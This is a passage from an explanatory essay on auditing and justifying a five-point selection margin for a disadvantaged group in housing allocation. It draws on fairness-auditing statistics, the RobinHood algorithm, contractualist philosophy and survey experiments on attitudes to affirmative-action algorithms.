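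If the agency resets its two cut-offs every round to produce the lead, the auditor can check the lead by counting. If the agency fixes the cut-offs in advance or uses a trained model, the auditor has to estimate the lead.

### What 1,000 applicants can show

The standard error of the lead measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another:

√(r_D(1 − r_D)/n_D + r_C(1 − r_C)/n_C) = √(0.33 × 0.67/400 + 0.28 × 0.72/600) ≈ 0.030

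The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.1 points, which is the observed lead minus 1.645 standard errors, so the data barely show that D does better at all. To bring the bound within one point of the estimate, the auditor would need about 24,000 applicants, or 24 rounds.

Even then the bound would be four points, not five. A rule whose true lead is exactly five points passes this test only 5% of the time, however many people apply. An agency will normally choose that rule because every extra point of lead reduces total benefit, but it has to aim for a larger lead to pass reliably. The table shows how many applicants the agency needs for an 80% chance of proving a five-point margin if it selects 30% of all applicants and 40% of applicants belong to D.

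| True lead | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 55,000 |
| 8 points | 6,100 |
| 10 points | 2,200 |
| 15 points | 560 |

With one round of 1,000 applicants, the true lead would have to be about 12.5 points. Compared with equal rates, that moves 30 places from C to D instead of 12. The additional 18 people in C would lose a place only to make the auditor's test easier to pass, which is hard to justify to them. Pooling several rounds is fairer because a smaller lead can then pass the test.

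The size of the smaller group limits how precisely the auditor can estimate the margin. If D had only 100 applicants, its rate alone would have a standard error of 4.7 points, and adding applicants to C would not reduce that error. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore gives the sample size an audit needs for each group rather than in total.

### Who has to prove what

The same data also can't show that the agency missed its margin, because the upper bound on the lead is 9.9 points, well above the required five. With 1,000 applicants, an observed lead between roughly 0.1 and 9.9 points proves neither compliance nor failure, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Whether an agency must prove that it met the margin or a critic must prove that it didn't, the side with the burden will usually fail.

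Many published tests need changing before they suit a margin. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object to comparing the gap alone with a threshold, because that treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They test whether the gap differs from zero, so an auditor checking for a margin m would have to replace zero with m. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) notes that some audit methods measure only the absolute size of a gap. These methods can't distinguish a five-point lead from a five-point deficit.

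The closest match is a one-sided test in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), which gives a lower bound on a gap in a chosen direction. If the bound is above the threshold, the gap exceeds the threshold. If it is between zero and the threshold, there is a gap, but perhaps not a large enough one. If it is zero, the data don't establish any gap in that direction. The researchers applied the test to 2,174 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had labelled high-risk. With 90% confidence, the share who reoffended was at least 2.51 percentage points higher among the Black defendants, which is above a one-point threshold but below a three-point one.

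Tang, Xie and Zhu also offer more sensitive tests for early warnings, which raise more false alarms. In simulated audits of 26 groups whose gaps were all exactly at the threshold, the strict test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive test did so in 90%. False alarms may be acceptable when the gap is something to avoid. But when the goal is to exceed the threshold, as with a required margin, the sensitive test would let agencies claim that a group has exceeded it when it hasn't. An early warning of a missed margin requires reversing the test, and they say a powerful reversed test is still hard to construct.

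Results near a threshold can also depend on the numerical settings used to run the model, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran audits of the same models under different settings. Of the 17 verdicts where the confidence interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. If an agency aims for exactly five points, the interval will usually contain the pass mark, so the auditor should fix these settings beforehand.

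### RobinHood

An agency can also build the test into the training of its decision rule. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm called RobinHood that does this. The user writes each fairness requirement as a formula g, which is zero or less when a rule is fair, and chooses an acceptable probability of error δ, such as 5%. RobinHood uses part of the training records (40% in the experiments) to search for a good rule and keeps the rest for a safety test, which calculates an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, RobinHood returns the rule. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test uses separate records because a search through many rules can easily find one that looks fair by luck.

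If the confidence bounds are valid, the probability that RobinHood returns a rule that breaks the requirement is at most δ. The researchers also prove, under some technical assumptions, that if a rule exists that more than meets the requirement, the chance that RobinHood returns a solution approaches 100% as the number of records grows.

RobinHood returns an unfair rule in at most 5% of runs, but more than 5% of the rules it returns may be unfair. Suppose the margin is five points and the search always settles on a rule with a true lead of 4.9. RobinHood would return "No Solution Found" at least 95% of the time, but every rule it did return would fall short of the margin. An agency that keeps rerunning the algorithm until it gets a rule loses the protection.

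The standard fairness definitions that the researchers write out for a bank limit differences between men and women in approval rates or errors in both directions, so none of them favours one group. But users can write their own formulas, and could require a margin m with g = m − (r_D − r_C). They need to write them carefully, because the guarantee covers the formula even if it doesn't express what they meant. For example, equalised odds should compare the two sexes' true positive rates with each other, and likewise their false positive rates, but the paper's formula subtracts one sex's true positive rate from the other's false positive rate, presumably by mistake.

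RobinHood is also more cautious than the simple test above, because it bounds each rate separately and then combines the worst cases. With 1,000 applicants in the safety test, D's observed rate of 33% has a lower bound of 28.4% and C's 28% has an upper bound of 31.6%, so D might be 3.2 points behind. To pass a five-point margin, D's observed lead would have to be about 13 points. With Hoeffding's inequality, an alternative bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution, the lead would have to be about 17 points.

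Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on tutoring, loans and predictions of reoffending. For the tutoring experiment, they invented an arithmetic operation and collected results from 1,403 women and 1,178 men, who each read one of three tutorials and answered ten questions. One tutorial explained the operation correctly to men and incorrectly to women. They then reweighted the results to imitate a population that was 80% male, where teaching women badly lowers the average score less.

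One loan experiment allowed approval rates for men and women to differ by up to 23 percentage points. It ran 50 trials with at most 400 training records. Algorithms without a safety test also soon found fair rules, and RobinHood's performance approached theirs as the number of records increased. In another loan experiment, which used a four-fifths ratio, RobinHood kept its failure rate to 5%. The loan and reoffending experiments both used 40% of the data for training and 60% for evaluation.

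These experiments give little evidence about whether RobinHood could find a rule with a five-point lead. With 400 training records, the safety test has only 240 people, which may be enough for a 23-point tolerance but not for a small margin. Guo and colleagues also write that RobinHood's trial-and-error search is hard to apply to large datasets and that its guarantee may reduce performance too much.

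### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A margin in outcomes is harder to check, even for a finished round, because many organisations record outcomes only for the people they select. Suppose the housing agency knows that 79 of the 132 people it selected from D and 126 of the 168 from C still have a home after two years, but doesn't know the outcomes of the 700 people it turned away. D's outcome rate could be anywhere from 20% to 87%, and C's from 21% to 93%, so D could be anywhere from 66 points ahead of C to 73 points behind.

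Comparing only the people selected can be highly misleading, especially about fairness, as Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulate lending in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. Their lender had to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group, within five percentage points. Among approved applicants, that share is always 100%, because all of them were approved, so the measured gap is always zero. Three existing fairness methods that relied on this measure left true gaps of 30 to 41 points.

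The researchers' own method predicts the missing outcomes and allows for errors in the predictions. It also approves some riskier applicants to find out whether they repay. The gap fell to three points, but the lender's reward was about a quarter lower. In a simulation of school admissions, no method brought the gap within the limit.

A housing agency can check the margin more easily than a lender can, because it can find out whether the people it turned away have homes two years later. Someone refused a loan has no repayment record for it. If the agency traced 100 randomly chosen refused applicants in each group, it would know D's lead to within about eight points either way, instead of about 70. Los Angeles's records already covered everyone assessed, although the researchers still had to model what would have happened under other policies.

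If the agency is designing a new rule, it could use the method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which applies RobinHood's approach to delayed outcomes and, like RobinHood, can return no solution. The agency would have to wait two years for the records, and its applicants may have changed by then.

### Changing applicants and repeated checks

Suppose the agency keeps its cut-offs at 0.72 for C and 0.536 for D, but the highest estimate in D falls from 0.8 to 0.7. D's selection rate drops to 23.4%, and its five-point lead becomes a deficit of 4.6 points. The auditor would usually detect a change that large in one round. If the highest estimate falls only to 0.76, D's lead shrinks to 1.5 points, and the auditor would typically need two rounds to show that the agency is missing its margin.

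*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes Giguere and colleagues' version of the safety test for a population whose demographic mix will change. The user supplies the new proportions, or a range for each. This version helps if the agency can forecast who will apply, but it doesn't cover a change in need within D, like the one in the example above.

If the agency resets its cut-offs every round, the lead stays at five points, so the auditor can't use it to detect such changes. The auditor should instead track the distance between the cut-offs. If that distance grows from 0.184 to 0.3, the agency is giving up more benefit for the same lead and should find out why.

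Repeated checks create another problem because most tests assume a single fixed dataset, as *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes. If an agency's true lead is exactly five points and it is tested separately on each year's applicants, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten years, and could then advertise only that result. The auditor should set the schedule in advance and either publish every result or use a test designed for repeated looks.

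### Wrong group labels

Errors in recorded group membership can make a margin look much larger than it is. Suppose the records put 10% of D's members in C and 10% of C's members in D, and the agency applies its usual cut-offs to the recorded groups. Members of C recorded as D face the lower cut-off and 46% of them get a place, while members of D recorded as C face the higher cut-off and only 10% get one. D's lead is then 8.2 points when measured by recorded group, but 0.9 points when measured by true group.

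A larger sample won't fix this, because the error is in the records of applicants' groups. An auditor could ask a random sample of applicants to confirm their group privately after the decisions, when they have nothing to gain from the answer. Research offers less help with this problem than with missing outcomes. Tang, Xie and Zhu, for example, leave the question of how to audit without reliable group data to future work.

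### Signs that C lost and D gained nothing

An agency can pass all these checks by levelling down. To detect this, the auditor should take the same applicants and apply the rule the agency would use without a margin. If C has fewer places than it would under that rule, and D has no more than it would, the agency has met the margin only by harming C. Comparing with last year's figures is less reliable, because a budget cut could also explain C's loss.

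With a margin in outcomes, the auditor should also check whether the people selected from C have lower estimated benefits than those refused.

Guo and colleagues enforce their fairness rule by multiplying each group's rewards by a weight, which rises for the group that is behind and falls for the other. A negative weight in the training software's settings means the software is improving its score by making that group worse off. An agency can prevent this by requiring every weight to stay above zero.

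A more general test is whether another rule would be better for both groups. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to look for one even when outcomes are missing for the people refused. In some cases they can construct a rule that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They measure unfairness as the absolute gap between the groups, so a smaller lead for D would count as an improvement. An audit of a margin would instead look for a rule that is more accurate for both groups and keeps D at least five points ahead. If such a rule exists, the agency can't use the margin to justify its extra mistakes about people in C.

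## Whether the margin can be justified to each person affected

The housing agency could show that its margin does more good than harm overall and still be unable to justify it to the people who miss out because of it. Adding up the effects on everyone allows large enough gains for some people to outweigh any loss to others. Several philosophers think a decision-maker should also be able to defend a rule to each person it affects.

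T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version of this idea, called contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, it holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can't reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens them. If every alternative would place a greater burden on somebody else, they have to withdraw their objection. People also object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one.

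Thomas Nagel had proposed a similar method in the 1970s. In *The Justification of Equality*, he describes utilitarianism as a kind of majority rule, because enough people's interests can outvote any one person's. Rights work more like a requirement of unanimity, since they give each person a limited veto. Nagel's own method, pairwise comparison, weighs each person's potential loss against every other person's and picks the option whose strongest individual complaint is weakest.

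### Running the comparison on the example

Replacing equal selection rates with a five-point margin moves 12 of the 300 places from C to D. If applicants know only which group they belong to, the chance of a place falls from 30% to 28% for each of the 600 people in C and rises from 30% to 33% for each of the 400 in D. The strongest complaint against the margin is the two-point loss to someone in C, and the strongest complaint against equal rates is the three-point gain that someone in D would miss, so pairwise comparison favours the margin.

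This comparison favours the margin only because D is smaller, since 12 places are 3% of 400 people but 2% of 600. If D had 600 applicants and C had 400, each person in C would lose three points and each person in D would gain two, and the comparison would favour parity. The comparison also gives the agency no reason to stop at five points. A ten-point margin would take another two points from each person in C and give another three to each person in D, and the same argument would apply at every step until D had all the places.

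*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes a more general form of this problem. Suppose Tom, Dick and Harriet have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, and could have 3, 1 and 2 instead. Tom would gain two units while Dick and Harriet would lose one each, so pairwise comparison favours the change, even though it only reassigns the same three levels. The same reasoning then favours moving to 2, 3 and 1, and from there back to 1, 2 and 3.

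The obvious remedy is to consider how badly off people are as well as how much they gain or lose. Nagel imagines a parent choosing between moving to a city, where their disabled child would get treatment, and moving to a suburb, where their healthy child would flourish. He thinks the disabled child's claim is more urgent even if the healthy child would gain more. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, is inclined to agree with Parfit that a benefit can matter more when the person would be worse off without it. To defend the margin, an agency therefore has to show that people in D have stronger claims, and it can't do this by pointing only to the change in chances.

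Once the agency has ranked the applicants, it can compare results instead of chances. The 12 people in C who lose their places under the margin have estimated benefits between 0.70 and 0.72, and the 12 in D who gain them have estimates between 0.536 and 0.56. The margin changes nothing for the other 976. If the strength of a complaint depends only on the estimated benefit, the strongest complaint against the margin comes from someone in C with an estimate of 0.72, and the strongest against parity comes from someone in D with an estimate of 0.56, so the comparison now favours parity. But parity also turns away people in C with higher estimates than some of those it selects from D. Only a single cut-off for everybody avoids this, so comparing results in this way ultimately favours having no fairness rule at all.

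The table shows how the answer changes with the measure of a complaint.

| Measure of a complaint | Strongest complaint against the margin | Strongest complaint against parity | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost chance of a place | 2 points | 3 points | Margin |
| Lost place, by estimated benefit | 0.72 | 0.56 | Parity |
| Same, if D's estimates are 25.6% too low | 0.72 | 0.75 | Margin |
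| Same, if benefits to D count 1.34 times | 0.72 | 0.75 | Margin |

The number of people affected may matter too. Scanlon's original test compared only the strongest complaint on each side, which made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five swimmers on one rock instead of one swimmer on another. Scanlon now calls that restriction a mistake, because people deciding whether to reject a principle have to consider everybody's reasons, not just the strongest opposing one. The lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and four claims remain. The five still complain separately, not jointly, but the others' claims make each complaint harder to answer.

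Suppose the agency's estimates are chances of still having a home in two years. The 12 places that the margin moves from C to D would have led to about 8.5 lasting homes in C, compared with 6.6 in D. If everyone's claim to a home is equally strong, the claims in D counterbalance all but about two of those in C, and people in C can reasonably reject the margin. D's claims would have to be stronger to change this. Scanlon has no general account of how many weaker claims counterbalance a stronger one, so the agency can't use his theory to work out how much stronger they would have to be.

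### Chances beforehand and results afterwards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Bob, a pedestrian accidentally killed by a careful driver, to explain the choice between judging principles by chances and judging them by results. If only results mattered, Bob could reject any principle that permits driving, because he would have been better off if nobody had driven, and no one else's inconvenience would have been as bad as his death. Before the accident, however, the benefits to Bob of living among cars outweighed his tiny risk of being killed. Scanlon favoured judging by results in his 1998 book, but he and most other contractualists now favour chances or a mixture of the two.

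Losing two percentage points is a small sacrifice too, but people in C get nothing in return. They are more like Jeb, an Amish farmer in another of the encyclopedia's examples, who lives under a flight path and has no use for aeroplanes. One possible answer to Jeb is that everyone gains from a broader principle that lets people live as they choose despite small risks to others. The agency can give a similar answer only if its own principle is broader than "D must lead by five points", which couldn't help anyone in C. A principle such as "We make up for exclusion wherever we can prove it" could one day help someone in that group.

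Scanlon's latest defence of contractualism depends on this kind of mutual benefit. In Parfit's example, Grey's organ would give White many more years of life than Grey would lose by giving it up. Parfit thought Scanlon's theory implied that Grey must hand it over. Scanlon replied that people should consider what it would be like to live under a rule that let others claim their organs. Anyone might need an organ or lose one, including one they had just received, so the rule would be worth much less than it seems. This reply works because anyone could gain or lose under the rule. The same is true of a margin for older or disabled people, since most people in C will grow old and some will become disabled. It isn't true of a margin for a racial group or a caste, so the agency needs a stronger reason for that margin.

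The timing of the decision also matters. Frances Kamm compares two ambulance policies. One lets drivers speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The other forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept speeding but not the ban on braking, even though the numbers are the same. An agency that adopts a margin before applications open is like a city that lets ambulances speed. If it waits until it has ranked the applicants, its staff can see whose places they are taking away. The agency should also honour any places it has already promised because, as Scanlon argues, people have strong reasons to want assurances they can rely on.

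Judging by chances also has a weakness, because the answer can depend on who knows what. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz, 100 people are working in a field with a hidden mine. One other person could disarm it but would certainly catch pneumonia. Otherwise, the mine will seriously injure one of the workers, which is ten times worse than pneumonia. Each worker faces only a 1% chance of injury, so on this approach the person facing certain pneumonia has the strongest complaint, and the mine should be left armed.

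The same thing could happen at the housing agency. Suppose it has complete records for C and can name the 12 people who would lose their places, but D's records are late. Each of those 12 faces a certain loss, while each person in D gains only three percentage points in their chance of a place. The comparison would then count against the margin because D's records are late. To avoid this, the agency should compare people in C and D as if it knew the same amount about both groups.

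*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) proposes that designers imagine being one of the people a system will judge, without knowing which one. By this standard, the best system gives a randomly chosen, risk-averse person the highest expected utility. A person with benefit b has utility b^α, with α between 0 and 1, so an extra unit of benefit adds more utility for people who have less.

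To apply this to housing, the agency can add what people already have to the benefit of a place. With α at 0.5, utility is the square root of a person's total. If everyone starts at the same level, the best policy is a single cut-off, and D stays 15.9 points behind. If people in C start at 1 and people in D at 0.5, on the same scale as the estimates, the best policy puts D almost exactly five points ahead. If people in D start at 0.75 instead, it leaves them about seven points behind. The agency can therefore derive a definite number from the veil of ignorance, but that number depends heavily on how far behind D starts and how much people dislike risk.

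Scanlon's test requires the agency to justify the margin to people who know who they are and what has happened to them, not to people behind a veil of ignorance. Someone in C who has just lost a home probably won't be satisfied to hear that they would have agreed to the margin if they hadn't known their own group, even if that is true.

### What the agency can tell four people

Ronald Dworkin distinguished *equal treatment*, getting the same share as others, from *treatment as an equal*, getting the same concern and respect. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes a sibling uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine treats them equally but doesn't show them equal concern. Nagel quotes a letter in which Rawls makes a similar distinction and calls the right to be treated as an equal more basic. Dworkin used his distinction in the 1970s to defend university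 preferences for Black applicants. On this view, all applicants have a right to equal consideration of their interests when the agency chooses its rule, but not to equal selection rates.

Someone in C with an estimate of 0.71 who loses a place because of the margin can complain that they would have benefited more than the person who took the place, that they never excluded anyone in D, and that the agency turned them down because of their group. The last complaint is separate from the loss itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can reject a rule that assigns a burden by race while accepting one that assigns the same burden at random, because the racial rule fails to respect them.

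The best reply to the person in C is that the estimates for D are too low, so accurate ones would have led to the same decision. If the reason is instead that people in D are worse off, the agency has to admit that it chose a smaller benefit for someone with a more urgent need over a larger benefit for the person in C. The weakest reply is that the margin compensates people in D, because the person in C can ask why they should bear the loss when the agency owes the compensation.

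Dworkin argued that a racial preference of this kind doesn't insult the people it disadvantages, because it doesn't express contempt for them. The encyclopedia's example of an insulting rule lets members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass while everyone else must keep off, and nobody can give a good reason for the exception. A margin with a published reason is different, but a person in C could still fairly object if the agency could have looked at individual need and used race because it was easier.

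The complaint is stronger if the person in C is poor. Suppose they sleep in a car, while the person in D who gets the place lives with relatives. The agency can't reply that people in D are poorer *on average*, because it has to justify its decision to an individual, and the average doesn't make this person in D any poorer. Contractualists allow principles to rely on general facts about people's situations when nobody can know more. That would excuse an agency that knows nothing about its applicants' circumstances, but not one that already has this information on the form.

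If the agency's reason is to help people who are worse off, this complaint succeeds, and the agency should change its rule so that poverty counts for people in both groups. If its reason is that D's estimates are too low, it can reply that the estimates already reflect both people's circumstances, provided they do. If its reason is that it owes D a debt, it can reply that the debt doesn't depend on who is poorer now. That reply is consistent, but it is hard to give to someone who sleeps in a car, and it only works if the agency or its predecessors wronged the person who got the place.

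People in D can object too. The margin makes no difference to 388 of the 400 applicants in D, since 120 would have got a place anyway and 268 still don't. One of the 268 could complain that the agency uses their disadvantage to justify a rule that helps other people. The agency might reply that their chance rose from 30% to 33%, but that would mislead someone with an estimate of 0.2, who had no chance under either rule.

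If the margin corrects the estimates, the agency can tell this person that others would benefit more, as it tells everyone else it turns away. But if the margin is compensation for a wrong to everyone in D, giving homes to 12 people doesn't compensate the other 388. The agency could draw the 12 extra places by lot among the 280 people in D whom parity would reject, giving each a 4.3% chance. This would reduce the total benefit by a further 3.2 units on average, because the winners would typically gain much less from a place than the 12 people who would otherwise get one. Paying everyone in D a smaller sum would probably be a better way to compensate them.

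Another person in D may not want the preference, and could say that neighbours will assume they got their home because of their group. Justice Clarence Thomas made this complaint in a 1995 Supreme Court case, writing that racial preferences "stamp minorities with a badge of inferiority". Of the 132 people in D whom the agency selects, 82 would have got a home with no fairness rule, but outsiders can't tell which ones, so all 132 may face the same suspicion.

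Justifying the margin as compensation answers this complaint well, since there is nothing inferior about being owed a debt. Justifying it as correction does too, because then nobody in D received a favour. A margin based on being worse off is harder to defend to this person, although there is less stigma in needing a home than in seeming unqualified for a job. The agency could also let people decline the preference and face C's cut-off. Someone with an estimate of 0.75 would lose nothing by declining, but someone with an estimate of 0.6 would lose their place, so the people who depend on the preference aren't really free to refuse it.

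Each person is entitled to hear the reason the agency actually used to set the margin, so the agency can't choose whichever reason best suits the person complaining. If it tells someone in C that the estimates for D were too low, and tells someone in D that their group is owed the margin, it has given two justifications that would normally require margins of different sizes.

### Reasons that people with different values can accept

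Even an honest reason may not persuade the person who hears it. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, defines accountability as a duty to justify a decision to someone, with a possible sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, might have to explain how its scoring system works and reconsider if the applicant rejects the explanation.

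This raises the question of whose standards the explanation should meet. Using the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, but using the applicant's would mean that even the most accurate and ethical system could fail because an applicant doesn't believe in statistics. Binns's answer is *public reason*, the idea that people who exercise power over others should justify it with principles that all reasonable people can share, despite their differences over religion and morality. The requirement covers factual claims as well as values, so the agency has to defend both its aims and its estimates.

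Scanlon criticises Gerald Gaus's approach, which requires a rule to be justifiable to each person in terms of that person's *own* values. An applicant in C who thought that people in D deserved no help could then veto the margin. Scanlon asks how this respects people whose need someone else dismisses. On his view, people have to take each other's reasons into account, even those of people they don't care about.

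The reasons for a margin differ in how well they meet Binns's standard. The claim that D's estimates are too low is the easiest to defend in public, because the agency can publish the data and let critics check it. Compensation rests on the widely shared principle that wrongdoers should make up for the damage they cause, but the agency has to prove the wrong. Repair is more controversial, since people disagree about how much of today's wealth gap comes from past injustice and whether inherited wealth is unfair in itself. Most people probably accept that worse-off people should get some priority, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a benefit to D should count 1.34 times as much or only 1.1 times as much.

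Binns expects people to arrive at shared principles by testing general principles and particular judgements against each other. One objection is that widely shared assumptions can be unfair to D. If nearly everyone believes that a low credit score shows bad character, a bank could appeal to that belief and seem to have justified itself. The test is therefore only useful if people in D can challenge the assumptions as well as the decision. The agency should give each rejected applicant its reason for the margin, the evidence for the margin's size and the cut-off that applied to them. It should also let them appeal to somebody who can change the decision.

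### Preferred impact

Some computer scientists have suggested the simpler test of whether people would prefer one rule to another. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) defines two versions for groups. A rule has *preferred impact* if every group gets at least as many good decisions as it would under parity. It has *preferred treatment* if no group would get more good decisions under the standard that applies to another group.

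The five-point margin fails both tests. It gives C a selection rate of 28%, compared with 30% under parity. When the number of places is fixed, no rule can give one group more than parity does without giving another group less. To keep C at 30% and put D at 35%, the agency would need 20 more places. The margin also fails the test of preferred treatment, because C's selection rate would rise from 28% to 46% under D's cut-off, and parity fails that test for the same reason.

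Preferred impact is more useful when places aren't limited. Zafar and colleagues tested it on invented data in which the most accurate system gave good decisions to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. Requiring parity reduced accuracy from 87% to 57%, partly because people in the better-off group were wrongly rejected. The best system with preferred impact was 76% accurate and gave both groups more good decisions than parity did. Preferred impact was also more accurate than parity on three sets of real data, about reoffending, income and police stops. Requiring preferred treatment as well sometimes lowered accuracy much further, and on the income data the combination was slightly less accurate than parity.

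This is a good argument against levelling down, but it can't show that a margin is justified to each person. Zafar and colleagues note that a group can do better as a whole while some of its members do worse, and that parity may sometimes be the right goal anyway. Heidari and colleagues also object that requiring every group to gain rarely helps much in choosing between systems in practice. In one of their examples, one system gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Four of the five would be clearly better off with the second system, but it can't be ranked higher by this test because one person loses 0.02.

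### The popularity of fair models

In *Popularizing Fairness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues define a fair model's popularity as the share of individuals whose chance of a good decision is no lower than under the model it replaces. In a small example, the old model gives each of four people in one group a 75% chance and each of two people in another group a 25% chance. One fairer model raises the second group's chances to 55% and leaves the first group's unchanged, so its popularity is 100%. Another fairer model has the same accuracy and the same gap between the groups, but lowers the chances of four of the six people.

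The researchers tested existing fairness methods on data about reoffending, income, crime and law school. Models that made decisions partly at random often had a popularity below 50%, while most models that gave definite yes-or-no answers did better. The housing example suggests why. The agency can move from parity to the five-point margin by changing its cut-offs or by choosing people from each group by lottery, and the same number of places moves either way. If it changes the cut-offs, only 12 people lose, and the margin's popularity is 98.8%. Its popularity falls to 40% under the lottery, because all 600 people in C lose two percentage points from their chance of a place.

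Estornell and colleagues also developed two ways to make a fair model more popular. One changes people's chances as little as needed to raise popularity to a chosen level. The other sorts people into bands by score and runs a separate lottery for each group in each band. In the experiments, yes-or-no models reached a popularity of 95%, and models with random decisions reached 80%, with little loss of accuracy. But the rate of false positives rose with popularity, because protecting people from losing out also protects those the old model selected by mistake.

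The measure counts only what happens to a person's own chances, which is a clear advantage. Someone's dislike of D has no effect on it, and Dworkin thought that a fair count of preferences should leave out such prejudice. But the measure also ignores how much each person loses. To raise the popularity of the housing lottery from 40% to 80%, the agency would have to spare 400 people in C and take six points from each of the other 200. At 95%, it would have to take 24 points from each of 50 people. A contractualist would normally object to this, because it makes the strongest individual complaint 12 times as large as at 40%.

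Popularity doesn't rule out levelling down either. If the agency started with no fairness rule and met the margin only by cutting C's places, that policy's popularity would still be 87.5%.

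## What people say about rules that favour a disadvantaged group

Psychologists have long studied reactions to affirmative action in jobs. *Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment* (Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues, 2006) reviews 35 years of this research. There is much less evidence about decisions made with software, or about how large a preference people would choose.

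### Experiments on hiring and bail

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 US residents. In one, 598 people read about software that scores job applicants and recommends whom to interview. In the other, 595 people read about software that scores defendants and recommends whom to release on bail. In both descriptions, the software had learned from past human decisions.

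Some participants also read that the software favoured historically marginalised groups, meaning it was more likely to recommend their members than other applicants with similar qualifications, or other defendants with similar charges and records. Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups, or that it treated all groups equally. A control group read nothing about groups. Everyone then rated the software on seven-point scales. The table shows differences between average ratings, with an asterisk where the difference could easily be due to chance.

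| Comparison | Hiring: fairness | Hiring: support | Bail: fairness | Bail: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment over favouring the marginalised | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.99 | 1.71 |
| Favouring the marginalised over favouring the privileged | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.25* | 0.37* |
| No information over favouring the marginalised | 0.55 | 0.34* | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In hiring, people liked equal treatment best but clearly preferred software that favoured marginalised groups to software that favoured privileged ones. In bail decisions, they rated the two kinds of favouritism about equally badly. Lima and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because job applicants compete with each other, whereas releasing one defendant doesn't keep another in custody. If so, people should react to a margin in allocating scarce housing more as they did in the hiring experiment.

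In the hiring experiment, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported software that favoured marginalised groups, and the less they liked software that favoured privileged ones. The published slopes imply that the most conservative participants supported the two types about equally, while the most liberal supported software that favoured marginalised groups nearly two points more. In the bail experiment, opinions differed most clearly by race. Participants who weren't white rated software that favoured marginalised groups 0.79 points higher for fairness than white participants did, and 0.94 points higher for support. Gender made no clear difference to how participants compared the types of software in either experiment.

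The researchers conclude that liberals and racial minorities rate software that favours the marginalised as positively as software that treats everyone equally, but their tables suggest that both groups, on average, preferred equal treatment. In hiring, the difference in fairness ratings hardly changes with political views, so even the most liberal participants probably rated equal treatment more than a point fairer. In bail, the averages imply that participants who weren't white rated equal treatment about 1.4 points fairer, compared with about 2.3 points among white participants.

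### Whether information about injustice changes minds

Before rating software meant to counteract unfairness, some participants read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had discriminated against marginalised groups and how this still affects people. Others only answered questions about how fair hiring or bail decisions are, and the rest did neither. Neither the paragraphs nor the questions had a detectable effect on ratings of the software, although people who read the paragraphs rated bail decisions about half a point less fair than people who only answered the questions.

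This is weaker evidence against explaining the reasons for a margin than it seems. Everyone who judged software that favoured marginalised groups read that those groups had historically faced discrimination, even if they hadn't seen the two paragraphs. The description also said that the software "was found to be prioritizing" these groups, which sounds more like an accidental bias than a policy somebody had adopted for a reason. People might react differently to an agency that announces a margin and explains it.

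Two older studies, from 2002, did find that beliefs about discrimination matter, but only for some people. In *Meritocracy and Opposition to Affirmative Action*, Son Hing, Bobocel and Zanna asked Canadian students about a company's plan to hire any woman, member of a visible minority or physically disabled person who met a minimum standard ahead of better-qualified applicants. The students thought they were helping a real company decide whether to adopt the plan. People who strongly believe in rewarding merit usually oppose such plans, but in these studies they were less opposed if they thought workplaces discriminated a great deal, whether they already believed this or the experiment had led them to. They may have reasoned that discrimination also violates merit, because it makes some people's qualifications look worse than they are.

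That is the correction argument, and it suggests which people an agency might persuade by publishing evidence that D's estimates are too low. Lima and colleagues averaged over all participants, so they could have missed an effect limited to those who care most about merit.

### Disagreement about who is disadvantaged

The descriptions in the hiring and bail experiments didn't name any groups, so Lima and colleagues asked participants which groups they thought of as historically marginalised. About 82% mentioned a racial or ethnic group, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes, 13% LGBTQ+ people, and only 5% disabled people. Participants mentioned women or men more often in the hiring experiment (31%) than in the bail experiment (15%), but mentioned people on low incomes twice as often in the bail experiment.

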